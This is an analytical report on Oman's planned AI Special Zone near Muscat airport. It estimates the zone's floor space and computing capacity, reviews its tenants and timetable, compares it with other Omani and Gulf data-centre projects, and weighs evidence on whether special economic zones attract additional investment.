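| AI Special Zone | RO106 million | 104,000 m² | RO1,019 |

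The AI zone's investment relative to its land area is closest to that of the hotels and mall, as one would expect if most of the money is for buildings. Factories need far more land for each rial invested.

The building complex in Dhahirah gives a rough idea of how much floor space the money could buy. It costs RO25.9 million for 37,300 square metres of built-up area, or about RO690 per square metre, including internal roads. At that price, RO106 million would buy about 150,000 square metres, equivalent to five-storey buildings on 30% of the site. Afouq would probably get less, because laboratories cost more than ordinary offices. Height limits near the airport could also restrict how much fits on the land.

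If Afouq could build even half of that space, thousands of people could work in the zone, so it may be harder to attract enough tenants than to provide enough room.

### How much computing could it buy?

Data centres are usually measured by the electrical power they can supply to their computers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from a research group that tracks the largest AI sites, estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of this, $30 billion pays for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, such as land, buildings, power equipment and cooling. One megawatt therefore costs about $44 million. If every rial of the investment went into computing, it would buy

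$$\frac{\$275\text{ million}}{\$44\text{ million per MW}} \approx 6 \text{ MW}.$$

Other estimates are similar. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (Investing.com, 2025) cites estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the research firm Bernstein and $50–60 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia.

The amount of computing would be much larger if someone else paid for the servers. An Omani consortium led by Mubbadrah Investment plans a $3 billion data centre of up to 400 megawatts elsewhere in the country, according to TradeArabia's *Mubbadrah consortium plans $3bn AI data centre facility in Oman* (2026). That is $7.5 million per megawatt, which is almost certainly too low to include AI chips.

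| Source of the cost | Includes servers? | Cost per MW | Most that $275 million could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | yes | $50–60 million | 5 MW |
| Epoch AI | yes | $44 million | 6 MW |
| Bernstein | yes | $35 million | 8 MW |
| Epoch AI | no | $14 million | 20 MW |
| Mubbadrah's plan | probably not | $7.5 million | 37 MW |

These are upper limits, because Afouq also wants to build offices, laboratories and training rooms. They are approximate for Muscat. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown*, for example, uses American taxes and water prices, and cooling is likely to be harder in Oman's climate.

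Bernstein estimates that a rack of Nvidia's GB200 system, which holds 72 AI processors, costs $5.9 million including the infrastructure around it. The full $275 million would therefore buy about 46 racks, or some 3,300 processors. The racks would fit in one hall, so the budget would limit the number of processors long before the land did.

A real data centre in the zone would probably be much smaller. At Epoch AI's price, even two megawatts would use about a third of the budget. That much could help start-ups adapt existing models or run them for Omani customers, but it would be far too little to train a leading AI model. The plan makes more sense as an office and laboratory district with some computing attached. A large cloud company could change this by paying for its own servers, if the site had enough electricity. Afouq and OPAZ do not seem to have published how much power the site will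 have.

### Are there any tenants?

No company appears to have publicly agreed to move in. Al Harthy said in August that Afouq was in discussions with large technology companies, including Microsoft and IBM, but did not specify what the talks were about. Microsoft could open a data centre in the zone, rent an office, or just provide courses and discounted cloud services to start-ups. The last possibility is quite plausible because OPAZ plans to have training facilities "in partnership with global technology companies", but it would bring Afouq much less rent.

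Afouq was also negotiating with international universities to set up a university specialising in AI. It could be a long-term tenant and bring in students and researchers. But it would take up much of a small site, and it would probably need the same national approvals as any other university in Oman.

In September 2025, Prime Group said it had already started forming global partnerships. By August 2026, Afouq had named companies it was talking to but had not announced a deal. That isn't very surprising, since a tenant has little reason to sign a lease for a building that won't exist for several years. But a university or a cloud company might need its own building and should want to influence the design, so if the talks are serious, agreements of this kind can be expected before construction begins.

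OPAZ does not yet seem to be offering space in the zone either. Its July magazine reported 189 investment opportunities across the zones and industrial cities OPAZ supervises, but none in the AI zone. The deals Arab News highlighted in October were in Sohar, Duqm and Salalah.

Hiring rules could put off some foreign companies. The legal website Decree states that Omanisation rules prohibit companies from employing foreign software engineers, and that this ban will apply in the zone. If so, the promise of work permits within five days would not help fill the job that many AI companies most need to fill. A strategic project might get around the ban through the four-year exemption from Omanisation quotas, but only if the exemption also covers jobs reserved for Omanis. A foreign start-up should ask OPAZ about this before it considers the tax benefits.

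### The timetable

The steps so far are mostly announcements and legal acts:

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | MTCIT launches the project | done |
| 30 April 2026 | The Sultan signs the founding decree | done |
| 1 May 2026 | OPAZ's chairman gives the site and its area | done |
| May 2026 | Afouq announces its licence | done |
| July 2026 | OPAZ publishes its lists of facilities and industries | done |
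| August 2026 | Afouq gives its investment estimate and start date | done |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | Construction of the first phase begins | expected |
| No public date | First phase opens; second and third phases begin | planned |

OPAZ's *Issue No 44 of Duqm Economist Highlights Investment Opportunities and Projects* (2026) dates the July magazine to the 11th. As of early December, neither OPAZ nor Afouq seems to have announced a change to the August timetable.

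In July, OPAZ was also still preparing its roadmap for the zone with MTCIT, and there is no sign that OPAZ has published it since. Besides the performance indicators, the roadmap is supposed to set out how the zone will be governed, who is responsible for what, and which policies and procedures will apply to investors. A useful roadmap would also cover the electricity supply and give opening dates for each phase, but OPAZ has not promised either.

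Afouq's schedule is slower than Al Rawdah's. Al Rawdah's developer began preparing the land in the first quarter of 2026, within about ten months of signing its agreement, and expected to start on infrastructure in the third quarter. Afouq plans to start construction on a far smaller plot roughly 17 to 20 months after announcing its licence. The comparison is a little unfair, because a developer can level desert before designing any laboratories. Afouq may also need the time to raise money.

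If the first buildings take 18 months to two years, companies could move in during 2029. The zone would then have only a year or two to contribute to the Eleventh Five-Year Plan, which ends in 2030. In May, Al Harthy said the project aimed to help raise the digital economy's share of GDP to 4.2%, the plan's target. On Afouq's timetable, Oman will have to achieve almost all of that increase without the zone.

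## How does the zone compare with other AI sites in Oman and the Gulf?

The AI Special Zone is among the smallest of Oman's AI projects. Developers have announced data centres of up to 400 megawatts elsewhere in the country, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have even larger plans. Most of the Omani projects are about as far along as the zone, with an agreement or an announcement but no building.

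### What else is Oman planning?

The most ambitious plan is the Digital Triangle, three data-centre hubs linked by fibre-optic cable so that if one failed, the others could keep working. Oman signed an agreement for it in September 2025 with the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), a Washington-based organisation, according to IntelliNews' *Oman, US-based IDCA sign pact to launch global first 'Digital Triangle'* (2025). IDCA is to build the hubs, write a national roadmap and standards for digital infrastructure, and help find investors.

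In July 2026, MTCIT's undersecretary, Ali Al Shidhani, said that Oman was developing "three digital hubs with gigawatt capacity", according to the Oman Observer's *Triple-hub Digital Triangle to anchor Oman’s AI ecosystem*. He could have meant one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) in total or at each hub.

Private companies have announced two large projects in Salalah, a port city in the far south. One belongs to Yamna, a UK-founded company backed by British investment funds. Its first phase would cost more than £1 billion (about $1.3 billion). Oman and the UK signed an agreement for the project in October 2026, during the Sultan's state visit, according to the Oman Observer's *Oman, UK seal deal for £1bn AI data centre in Salalah* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Oman and UK Outline Salalah AI Center Plan* (2026), the British Foreign Office forecast more than 100 skilled jobs in Britain but gave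 no figure for Oman and no construction schedule.

Yamna's project is almost certainly Al Khadra Digital, which Prabhu (2026) covered in *$1.3 bn Al Khadra Digital project to bolster Oman's AI hub ambitions* on 24 October, shortly after the deal. Both are priced at $1.3 billion, and two separate data centres at that price in one week would be unlikely.

The company is new to data centres. Until 2026 it concentrated on green hydrogen, and it is a partner in a hydrogen and ammonia project in Dhofar, the governorate around Salalah, according to the Oman Observer. In November, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment, signed an agreement to advise on the data centre. An advisory agreement does not commit the IFC to lend anything, though *IFC backs Yamna’s $1.3 bn AI data centre in Oman* (Prabhu, 2026) may suggest a loan.

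In the other Salalah project, a consortium under the Omani group Mubbadrah Investment wants to build a $3 billion data park. The consortium announced it at a signing ceremony in London during the same state visit, according to MEED's *Mubbadrah-led group plans $3bn AI data centre in Oman* (2026). Despite the signing, *New partnership eyed for $3 bn Salalah AI data park* (Prabhu, 2026) still called the park "proposed" on 3 November.

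The $3 billion would cover buildings and electricity, among other things, according to Al Maashani's *Mubbadrah details scope of planned $3 bn Salalah AI investment* (2026). Compute Forecast's *Consortium Unveils Plans for 400MW AI Data Center in Oman* (2026) calls the sum an "initial investment". Both descriptions fit the earlier estimate that the $3 billion excludes AI chips. Filling 400 megawatts with servers would cost another $12 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware.

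These are the main projects, with the AI Special Zone for comparison:

| Project | Backer | Planned size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Triangle | MTCIT and IDCA | gigawatt scale | agreement from September 2025 |
| Salalah data park | Mubbadrah consortium | up to 400 MW, $3 billion | proposal |
| Salalah AI data centre (Al Khadra Digital) | Yamna | over £1 billion in the first phase | agreement from October 2026 |
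| AI-ready data centres | O-Green, a state-backed clean energy company | 200 MW by 2028 | target |
| Green data centre | Italian, Omani and Emirati companies | about 150 MW | joint development agreement from May 2026 |
| Khazaen campus, Barka | not clear | 45 MW | plan |
| AI area at Duqm | OPAZ | 18 km² | land, with drone trials in the wider zone |
| AI Special Zone, Muscat | Afouq | about 0.1 km², $275 million | construction due to start in late 2027 |

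The figures for the smaller projects come from Prabhu's *O-Green targets 200 MW of AI-ready data centre capacity by 2028* (2026) and *45MW AI data centre campus planned at Khazaen* (2026), and from TradeArabia's *Italy, Oman sign 150 MW green data centre project*. Five companies have agreed to develop the 150 MW project together, according to Muscat Daily's *Five firms sign deal to develop green data centre in Oman* (2026). Companies usually sign this kind of agreement before raising the money to build.

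The four projects with a stated capacity add up to about 795 megawatts. The real total could be lower, because O-Green might be counting a share in someone else's project, and some of these sites could become part of the Digital Triangle.

Oman's existing data centres are tiny by comparison. Oman Data Park, a local cloud company that opened in 2012, runs five with a combined 10 megawatts and hopes to reach 20, according to its *CEO’s interview on The Energy Year*. Varma reports in *Ooredoo launches Salalah data centre to strengthen Oman’s role* that the telecoms group Ooredoo has launched a data centre in Salalah with room for 125 racks of servers, growing to 500. These facilities already exist, unlike most of the projects in the table.

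### The other AI zone, at Duqm

Oman already had something it called an AI zone before the Sultan's decree. OPAZ's *MoU signed on smart cities and digital innovative applications in economic zones* (January 2026) mentions "an artificial intelligence zone covering an area of 18 square kilometres" at Duqm, more than 170 times as large as the Muscat site. The Duqm zone appears to be a district inside the existing special economic zone there, not a legal zone with its own royal decree.

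OPAZ mentioned it when announcing a partnership with the Ibn Firnas Drone Center, a government-owned company. Drones at Duqm have already inspected the port's quay and cranes, delivered parcels and food, and mapped the area. The partners also planned a smart-city pilot in the first year and at least one hackathon.

Duqm is a much better place than Muscat for this kind of work because it has a port and plenty of open land, while the Muscat site is next to a busy airport. OPAZ's announcement described no data centre in the AI area and named no tenants, so the 18 square kilometres of available land are little indication of how much AI activity there is.

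### Is the Muscat zone meant for start-ups and laboratories?

Most of the large-scale computing will probably go somewhere other than the Muscat zone. When Al Shidhani described the policy in July 2026, he put the Digital Triangle under infrastructure and called the Muscat zone a "magnet" for entrepreneurs, innovators and researchers who would build new products. The ministry had presented them as two projects from the beginning, and Middle East AI News' *Oman, Egypt partners announced $265 million AI zone* reported that the zone was for technology start-ups and the Triangle for gigawatt-scale data centres.

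The budget also supports this division. The zone's entire investment would buy about six megawatts of AI computing, so even the modest Khazaen campus would have more than seven times as much capacity.

The Muscat site has enough land for a large data centre. Khazna, a data-centre company from the UAE, has bought 225,000 square metres in Dammam, in eastern Saudi Arabia, for up to 200 megawatts, according to MEED's *UAE’s Khazna acquires land for 200MW Dammam data centre* (2025). At the same density, the Muscat site could hold about 90 megawatts, but that would leave no room for laboratories or offices. These would make better use of land next to an airport, because engineers and investors need to catch flights.

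Afouq still wants a data centre in the zone, and Computer Weekly's *Can Oman become the Gulf’s third AI infrastructure hub?* calls the zone the "centrepiece" of a strategy that includes AI-ready data centres. A small data centre would fit the start-up model, since young companies could use it for testing. The tax break gives the operator of a large one no reason to choose Muscat over Oman's other zones, because the same law covers those zones too.

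One weakness of this division is that nothing yet connects the two halves. A start-up in Muscat would benefit from a data centre in Salalah only if it could rent computing there at a good price. The government could arrange this by reserving some capacity for Omani companies. Otherwise, foreign customers might take most of it.

### How far ahead are Saudi Arabia and the UAE?

In Saudi Arabia, the AI company Humain and the developer DataVolt have started building a 100-megawatt data centre at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Humain is owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund. The companies expect the data centre to open in 2028. It is part of a 360-megawatt phase of a campus planned to reach 1.5 gigawatts.

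Even this project has become less ambitious in the short term. In February 2025, the developer planned to have a first phase of 300 megawatts running by 2028, according to Arab News' *Oxagon to host one of the world’s largest AI data centers* (2025). It now promises only a third of that by the same year. If a developer with a sovereign wealth fund as a partner has had to scale back, Oman's private consortia will probably have delays too.

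The campus is still far bigger than anything in Oman, and Arab News put DataVolt's investment in it at $5 billion.

Other Saudi plans are at an earlier stage. Humain and AirTrunk, an Asia-Pacific data-centre company, agreed in 2025 on a campus that would cost about $3 billion, according to Saudi Gulf Projects' *HUMAIN and AirTrunk to Build $3 Billion Data Centers in Saudi Arabia* (2025). According to Dayanand's *Khazna to add 1 GW data centre capacity across key markets*, Khazna intends to add more than a gigawatt across its markets by 2030, including 400 megawatts in Saudi Arabia.

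The UAE's main project is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 and American partners announced in May 2025. One gigawatt of it, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI and its partners, who planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. That first stage would have 20 times the capacity of Oman Data Park's five sites.

The gap in capital is just as wide. According to MEED's *Data centres churn investments*, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX aimed to build up $100 billion in assets with its partners within a few years, and Riyadh was preparing an AI initiative of similar size. Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region* (2025) forecast actual spending of $5–7 billion across the six Gulf monarchies in 2026. The Muscat zone's budget for all three phases is about 4–6% of that. The two Salalah projects, at $4.3 billion together,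 would account for most of the 2026 forecast, so their developers would presumably have to spread the money over several years.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE also have customers, most obviously OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. In Saudi Arabia, government work is becoming "a core anchor" of the data-centre market, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Saudi Arabia's Data Centre Expansion*. Oman's government can provide some demand too, and Computer Weekly reports that 62 public bodies already use cloud services. But Oman has only about a seventh of Saudi Arabia's population. Neither Yamna nor Mubbadrah seems to have named a customer for Salalah.

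### Zone rules in the three countries

Saudi Arabia has issued rules specifically for cloud companies, but Oman has not done the same for AI. Saudi Arabia's Cloud Computing Special Economic Zone opened in 2023 with tax benefits and simpler procedures, according to PwC's *Unlocking the data centre opportunity in the Middle East*. Detailed regulations for that zone and three others took effect on 15 April 2026, about two weeks before the Sultan signed Oman's AI decree. *Saudi Arabia Issues Regulations for Special Economic Zones* (2026), by the law firm Al Tamimi, summarises them.

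| | Muscat AI zone | Saudi cloud zone |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | OPAZ, the general zones authority | the communications and technology regulator, with Riyadh's city commission |
| Rules | the same as in Oman's other zones | its own regulation |
| Company law | national law, with a few exceptions | exempt from the national Companies Law |
| Type of company | no special type for the zone | a Saudi limited liability company with its headquarters in the zone |
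| Quotas for local staff | national quotas | a rate for the zone, which takes the supply of local talent into account |

The last row could matter most to an AI company. Saudi officials can lower the quota in the cloud zone if they decide there are too few Saudi specialists, while a small company in Muscat has to meet Oman's national quotas. But the Saudi rules are stricter about how a foreign company sets up, because it has to put a subsidiary's headquarters in the zone and can't just open a branch.

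The Saudi zone is also more practical for data centres because providers can build where there is enough land and electricity. When the government launched it in 2023, it based the zone in Riyadh but let cloud providers put their data centres in different parts of the country. Oman's decree limits the AI zone's benefits to one small plot, although a data centre can apply for similar benefits in another Omani zone.

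The UAE has dozens of free zones, which compete with each other and with foreign ones. Two financial zones, in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, have their own data protection laws and English-language courts, which may reassure a foreign start-up more than a tax break would. On tax, Muscat is sometimes better. A company in a UAE free zone pays no corporate tax on qualifying income but 9% on the rest, which often includes ordinary sales to local businesses. An eligible company in Muscat would pay nothing on such sales during its tax holiday.

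### Is Oman's case convincing?

Al Shidhani told Computer Weekly that Oman's offer "extends beyond traditional investment incentives" and pointed to control over data, good connections and long-term development. The magazine adds lower infrastructure costs and neutrality. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others, and officials don't claim that Oman can outspend its neighbours.

Oman's best advantage is its submarine cables. It has one of the Middle East's highest concentrations of cable landings, with direct routes to Asia, Africa and Europe. Ooredoo built its Salalah data centre together with a landing station, which suggests that at least one company values the location. Short routes help most when a data centre answers requests from users abroad, because each request has to travel there and back. They help much less with training a model, which can run for weeks with little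 outside traffic. Oman also has competition for this business, and *The Gulf's AI boom is driving the race to control the data* (Hancock, 2026) describes that competition as a race.

The cables give the Muscat zone little advantage over Dubai or Riyadh, where start-ups can also get the fast, reliable connection they need.

**Cost** is harder to judge, because the announced budgets cover different things and often leave out the servers. Oman Data Park's chief executive called the country's power abundant and affordable, but he was promoting his own business. Ahmad Khalafallah, the chief information officer of an Egyptian car company, told Computer Weekly that Oman would help make AI more affordable if it offered competitive energy prices. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have some of the world's cheapest solar power, so Oman would need very low energy prices to undercut them.

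It would also need enough electricity. Wind and solar farms produce well below their maximum on average. If the average is 35%, supplying a constant 400 megawatts takes about

$$\frac{400\text{ MW}}{0.35} \approx 1{,}140\text{ MW}$$

of wind and solar capacity, plus batteries or a grid connection for calm nights. Cooling would add to this. Yamna's hydrogen project is supposed to have 4.5 gigawatts of wind and solar, which shows that developers believe Dhofar has the resources, but the project needs that power to make ammonia. MEED's *Oman’s data centre push puts power to the test* (2026) treats electricity as the main test of the country's plans. Low-carbon power could still be a real advantage, since data-centre investment tends to follow it, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026).

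**Neutrality** has some basis in Oman's foreign policy. In October 2026, its foreign minister argued for a Gulf security framework that would include Iran and Iraq as well as the six monarchies, according to a news list on the Foreign Ministry's *United Kingdom* page. IDCA's chairman, Mehdi Paryavi, has called Oman "the Switzerland of the Middle East", but his organisation has the contract for the Digital Triangle, so he is not an impartial source. Switzerland also avoids military alliances, while Oman has a joint defence agreement with the UK, which the two countries reaffirmed in the *UK-Oman joint statement on Omani State Visit* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

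Omani ministries and banks have a good reason to use a data centre in Oman, because it keeps their data under national control. This is a weak reason for other customers. A Saudi ministry that wants control over its data, for example, will keep it in Saudi Arabia, and the Zones Law gives foreign customers no special protection that might change this.

### The Counterpoint analyst's reply

Ahmad Shehab, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thinks Oman's advantages are too small to close the gap. In Counterpoint's 2025 index of AI cities, Dubai came fourth and Abu Dhabi eighth, while Muscat was not in the top 100. He told Computer Weekly that Oman's strategy would probably strengthen its own economy but was "unlikely to turn Oman into a regional hub under the current parameters". He argues that money and processors aren't enough, and that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have spent years building regulation,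 skilled workers, start-ups and partnerships with large cloud companies.

The ranking is limited evidence because it predates the decree. It also ranks cities, so it may be of little use for judging a data centre in Salalah that serves users abroad. A remote site can succeed with few start-ups nearby, as long as it has power, cables and a customer.

Shehab's argument is much stronger against the Muscat zone, which depends on the things he lists. Start-ups want to be near engineers, investors and other start-ups, and Oman has few AI companies. Cheap office space might attract some founders, but one who needs to hire ten machine-learning engineers would find them far more easily in Dubai. Oman also plans to start taxing high salaries in 2028, while Saudi Arabia and the UAE don't tax salaries.

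Two people in Computer Weekly's article suggest a more modest role for Oman. Kamel Al-Tawil of Equinix, a data-centre company that has sites in Oman, said the country would complement its larger neighbours more than compete with them. Irina Albanese of the logistics company DHL expects a connected region with room for smaller markets, especially where AI is close to real operations. For Oman, this could mean ports, logistics and energy. That aim is realistic, but it favours Duqm, which has the port, over a campus in Muscat.

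### Can Oman get the chips?

Large AI data centres in the Gulf mostly depend on processors from American companies such as Nvidia, so the US government can influence which projects go ahead. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send the most advanced AI chips to Oman, as they have for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many chips most countries could import. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply, but left the older licence requirement in place.

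That was the position at the end of 2025. The US has often changed its chip rules, so a developer should check for later changes before ordering.

Companies in neighbouring countries have obtained US licences for large chip purchases. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. That is more than ten times as many as the Muscat zone's whole budget could buy. Both companies have powerful state backing and close ties to American technology firms. Yamna and Mubbadrah would have to win approval without the same connections, although British support might help Yamna.

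The licence conditions could also conflict with Oman's neutrality. A neutral country can serve customers from rival powers, including China. American officials restrict these chips largely to keep them from Chinese companies, so they would probably want to limit who could use a data centre in Salalah. Oman may have to choose between the best processors and some of the customers its neutrality would attract.

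The zone in Muscat is less exposed to this problem because its start-ups could rent processors in Europe or the UAE over the internet instead of importing them. A strict US policy would hurt the zone mainly if Afouq wanted to build a large AI data centre on the site, or if the US also restricted remote access.

### Did the Iran war help or harm Oman's chances?

The war between Iran and the US and Israel, which began at the end of February 2026, changed how investors see the whole region. Oman's good relations with Iran evidently did not keep it out of danger. On 1 March, the second day of the war, the British prime minister expressed support for Oman "in the face of Iran's widespread and uncontrolled retaliation", and he and the Sultan discussed the rising number of people injured in strikes, according to the UK government's *PM call with the Sultan of Oman* (2026).

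A ceasefire was in place by 12 April, when the UK prime minister and the Sultan of Oman discussed peace talks in Pakistan and safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the UK government's *PM call with the Sultan of Oman* (2026). In October, the prime minister thanked Oman for its work to reopen the strait. The region was still tense that month, when TradeArabia carried reports that the oil company Aramco had ordered staff to leave its headquarters in Dhahran for their safety. Dhahran is next to Dammam, where Khazna bought its land.

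Oman's location now looks more valuable. Ships bound for Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and most ports in the UAE have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, but Muscat, Duqm and Salalah are all outside it. If the strait closed, a developer in Salalah, more than 1,000 kilometres away, could still bring in transformers and cooling equipment by sea. Cables that land in Salalah also avoid the strait. The war also gave companies a reason to keep copies of their data in more than one Gulf country. Computer Weekly reported that Amazon's cloud service had outages in the UAE during the conflict. A second site in Oman could have helped some of Amazon's customers.

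The advantage of being outside the strait is not unique, since Oxagon is on the Red Sea, although shipping there has also been disrupted. Lenders and insurers may also treat the Gulf as a single risky region, however far apart two sites are. If a developer borrowed $900 million for a project of Yamna's size, each extra percentage point of interest would cost it $9 million a year.

British export finance could offset some of this. The UK has raised the amount it can provide to support exports to Oman by £1.6 billion, to £7 billion. A developer that bought British equipment for a data centre might get a cheaper loan, but the £7 billion is a maximum and none of it is reserved for AI.

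Developers have continued to pursue projects in Oman and Saudi Arabia since the war began. Oman signed its Salalah deals in October, and Humain and DataVolt started building at Oxagon around September. The Saudi project is better evidence of developers' confidence because abandoning a construction site costs far more than abandoning an agreement.

The Muscat zone may open too late to attract start-ups that left Dubai because of the war. They would have needed offices in 2026, and Afouq's first buildings are unlikely to open before 2029. Muscat is also less than 400 kilometres from the Strait of Hormuz, much closer than Salalah, and a site beside an airport is less attractive whenever a conflict closes the airspace.

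## Do special economic zones attract investment that would not have come anyway?

Special economic zones sometimes attract additional investment, but usually less than the number of companies in them suggests. China's zones brought in a lot of new foreign investment, while the average zone in a large international study grew no faster than its country. Oman's own record is hard to judge because OPAZ mostly publishes the value of the contracts it signs, not what companies later spend.

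### Why counting companies isn't enough

A company with an office in the AI Special Zone may have come to Oman because of the tax exemption. Or it may have planned to open in Muscat anyway, or moved from another part of the city. Oman gains investment only if the company would otherwise have stayed away. Economists call such investment "additional".

Relocation could be a serious problem in Muscat. A software company elsewhere in the city pays 15% income tax, so it has a reason to move to the zone, and the founding decree has no rule against it. The easiest tenants for Afouq to find would be the few dozen AI companies already in Oman. If 20 of them moved in, the zone would look busy without adding to the number of AI companies in the country.

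In Colombia, many small domestic companies obtained free-zone status under a scheme that didn't require them to move to a zone, according to *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter of the *World Investment Report 2019* by UNCTAD, the UN's trade body. In the Philippines, the share of foreign investment that went to zones rose from 30% in 1997 to more than 81% in 2000. The zones may have attracted new investors, or investors who were coming anyway may have chosen a zone for its benefits.

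Even some investment promotion agencies doubt that zones attract additional investment. In an UNCTAD survey of 120 agencies in 110 economies, 47% said that zones had given foreign investment a significant boost, but 30% said that zones had not attracted significantly more of it. At least 15% thought that their zones had mostly attracted investors who would have come to the country anyway.

### What does an additional job cost?

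Suppose 50 companies move into a zone. Each employs 20 people and makes a taxable profit of RO200,000 a year, so it would normally pay RO30,000 in tax. The zone then has 1,000 jobs, and the exemptions are worth RO1.5 million a year, or RO1,500 per job.

That figure is misleading. A company that came only because of the exemption would otherwise have paid Oman nothing, so the government loses no income tax by exempting it. The whole loss comes from companies that would have been in Oman anyway, and they bring no additional jobs. If *a* is the share of companies that are additional, the yearly cost is

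$$\text{cost per additional job} = \frac{1-a}{a} \times \text{RO }1{,}500.$$

| Additional companies | Additional jobs | Tax lost per year | Cost per additional job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 800 | RO300,000 | RO375 |
| 25 of 50 | 500 | RO750,000 | RO1,500 |
| 10 of 50 | 200 | RO1,200,000 | RO6,000 |
| 5 of 50 | 100 | RO1,350,000 | RO13,500 |

The zone has 50 companies and 1,000 workers in every row, but the cost of an additional job varies by a factor of 36.

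The example leaves out public spending on roads, power lines and staff, which adds to the cost of each additional job. It also assumes that the additional companies hire people who would otherwise be out of work or abroad. When a new company in the zone hires an engineer from a bank in Muscat, Oman gains a job only if the bank finds a replacement.

An income tax exemption costs the government nothing if a start-up never makes a profit, but it also gives that start-up little reason to come. Exempting established, profitable companies that were already in Muscat would be an expensive mistake.

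### Measuring zones from space

Few countries publish good data on their zones, so Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019), in *Toward economically dynamic special economic zones in emerging countries*, used satellite images instead. They measured how much light 346 zones in 22 countries gave off at night in 2007 and 2012, and treated the change as a sign of economic growth. They checked the method against company and employment data from some of the zones, and brighter zones tended to have more companies and jobs.

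The results were modest. Light from the zones grew by 14.7% on average over the five years, but the median was only 2.8%, so a few very successful zones raised the average. Only 65 of the 346 zones grew considerably faster than their country, and about a quarter grew considerably slower. Zones grew fastest in their early years and then slowed.

Frick and colleagues also tested which features went with faster growth. The AI Special Zone has some of them:

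| Feature | Link with zone growth | AI Special Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Size | larger zones grew faster | a fifth of the size of the smallest zone in the study |
| Location | zones near the largest city grew faster | in the capital region |
| Local incomes | zones in poorer regions grew faster | in one of Oman's richer regions |
| High-technology focus | slightly slower growth, but weak evidence | yes |
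| Tax exemption | no link overall, positive in richer countries | yes, for at least ten years |
| Private operator | no clear link | yes |
| One-stop shop | no clear link | yes |

The link between tax breaks and growth turned positive once a country's GDP per head passed about $5,100. Oman's is roughly $20,000, so the result is better for Oman than it first appears. Earlier findings on tax breaks were mixed. A 2011 study of up to 77 zones by Thomas Farole, which the paper reviews, found no link between tax holidays and growth in jobs or exports, while studies from the investor's side found that incentives mattered.

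The study is a poor match for the Muscat zone. It excluded zones smaller than 50 hectares, and only one of its 346 zones specialised in services. The satellites recorded light in cells of about one square kilometre, so the AI zone would fill about a tenth of a cell, next to a brightly lit airport. Light is also a poor measure of growth for software companies, which can double their sales without using more of it.

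The study also doesn't establish whether the investment was additional. If a factory moves into a zone from the other side of town, the zone gets brighter without increasing the country's total light. The links in the table are also correlations, which could arise, for example, if governments build their largest zones where they already expect growth.

### Results from China and India

To show that a zone caused investment, researchers need a comparison, such as similar cities that got a zone later or not at all. The most favourable evidence is from China, where, according to UNCTAD, research found that zones had a strong positive effect on foreign investment, including sites built from scratch, and did not seem to crowd out domestic investment.

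China's experience may not apply to Oman. China opened its first zones when foreign companies could do very little in the rest of the country, so the zones gave them access they could not otherwise get. Oman already gives foreign investors most of the freedom to operate outside its zones that they would have inside them, so the Muscat zone offers them much less that is new.

Hyun and Ravi (2019) used night lights to study India's zones and the areas around them. UNCTAD reports that they found a lasting rise in economic activity well beyond the zones' boundaries. Workers with high incomes gained the most, and those with low pay and little education did not benefit significantly. But VoxDev's *Special economic zones in Africa* describes the Indian evidence as mixed, and mentions trouble acquiring land, poor governance and weak links to local companies.

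The Muscat zone also risks having weak links to the local economy. An AI company there might rent its processors abroad, hire foreign engineers and sell to foreign customers. It would then buy little locally beyond office space and meals.

### Is high technology a bad choice for a zone?

Focusing a zone on high technology is risky in a country that lacks skilled workers and research institutions. In the satellite study, high-technology zones grew about 3 to 5 percentage points less than other zones over the five years, though the difference was only weakly significant and disappeared in one version of the analysis. The failure was clearer in Bangladesh, where the early zones tried to attract high-technology companies without success, and investment took off only when the authorities let in clothing manufacturers.

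Oman is much richer than Bangladesh was and has better infrastructure, but it has the same shortage of specialists. It can't fall back on clothing factories in Muscat, because wages are too high and ten hectares is too little land.

The zone may have more in common with a science park, which typically rents offices and laboratories to young companies and has ties to a university. Most science parks offer no special tax treatment. The European Union had 366 science and technology parks in 2013, with a total of 28 million square metres of floor space, about 40,000 organisations and 750,000 workers, according to an EU report cited by UNCTAD. That is an average of about 76,500 square metres, 110 organisations and 2,000 workers per park.

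With only half the floor space that Afouq's budget could buy, the zone would be about as large as an average European park. To fill that space as European parks do, Afouq would need more than twice as many tenants as Oman has AI companies.

The European parks show that technology companies will gather in a park without a tax holiday, but many of those companies might have existed anyway and rented offices elsewhere in the same city. The parks also relied on public money, which covered €4.8 billion of the €11.7 billion invested in them from 2000 to 2012.

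### What does Oman's RO22.4 billion measure?

"Committed" investment in OPAZ's zones and industrial cities was RO22.4 billion at the end of 2025, RO1.4 billion more than a year earlier, according to OPAZ's *Total committed investment in economic, free, and industrial zones* (2026). The increase is the value of 325 contracts that investors signed during the year. OPAZ does not seem to publish how much of the RO22.4 billion investors have spent.

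Duqm's investment total seems to rise as soon as an investor signs, long before the project is finished. Duqm had commitments of RO6.3 billion at the end of 2024 and signed agreements worth RO94 million in 2025. Its new total was RO6.394 billion, according to the Oman Observer's *SEZAD investments reach RO 6.394 billion in 2025*. ACME's green hydrogen plant at Duqm was about half built at the end of 2025, and a green steel plant there was less than a third built.

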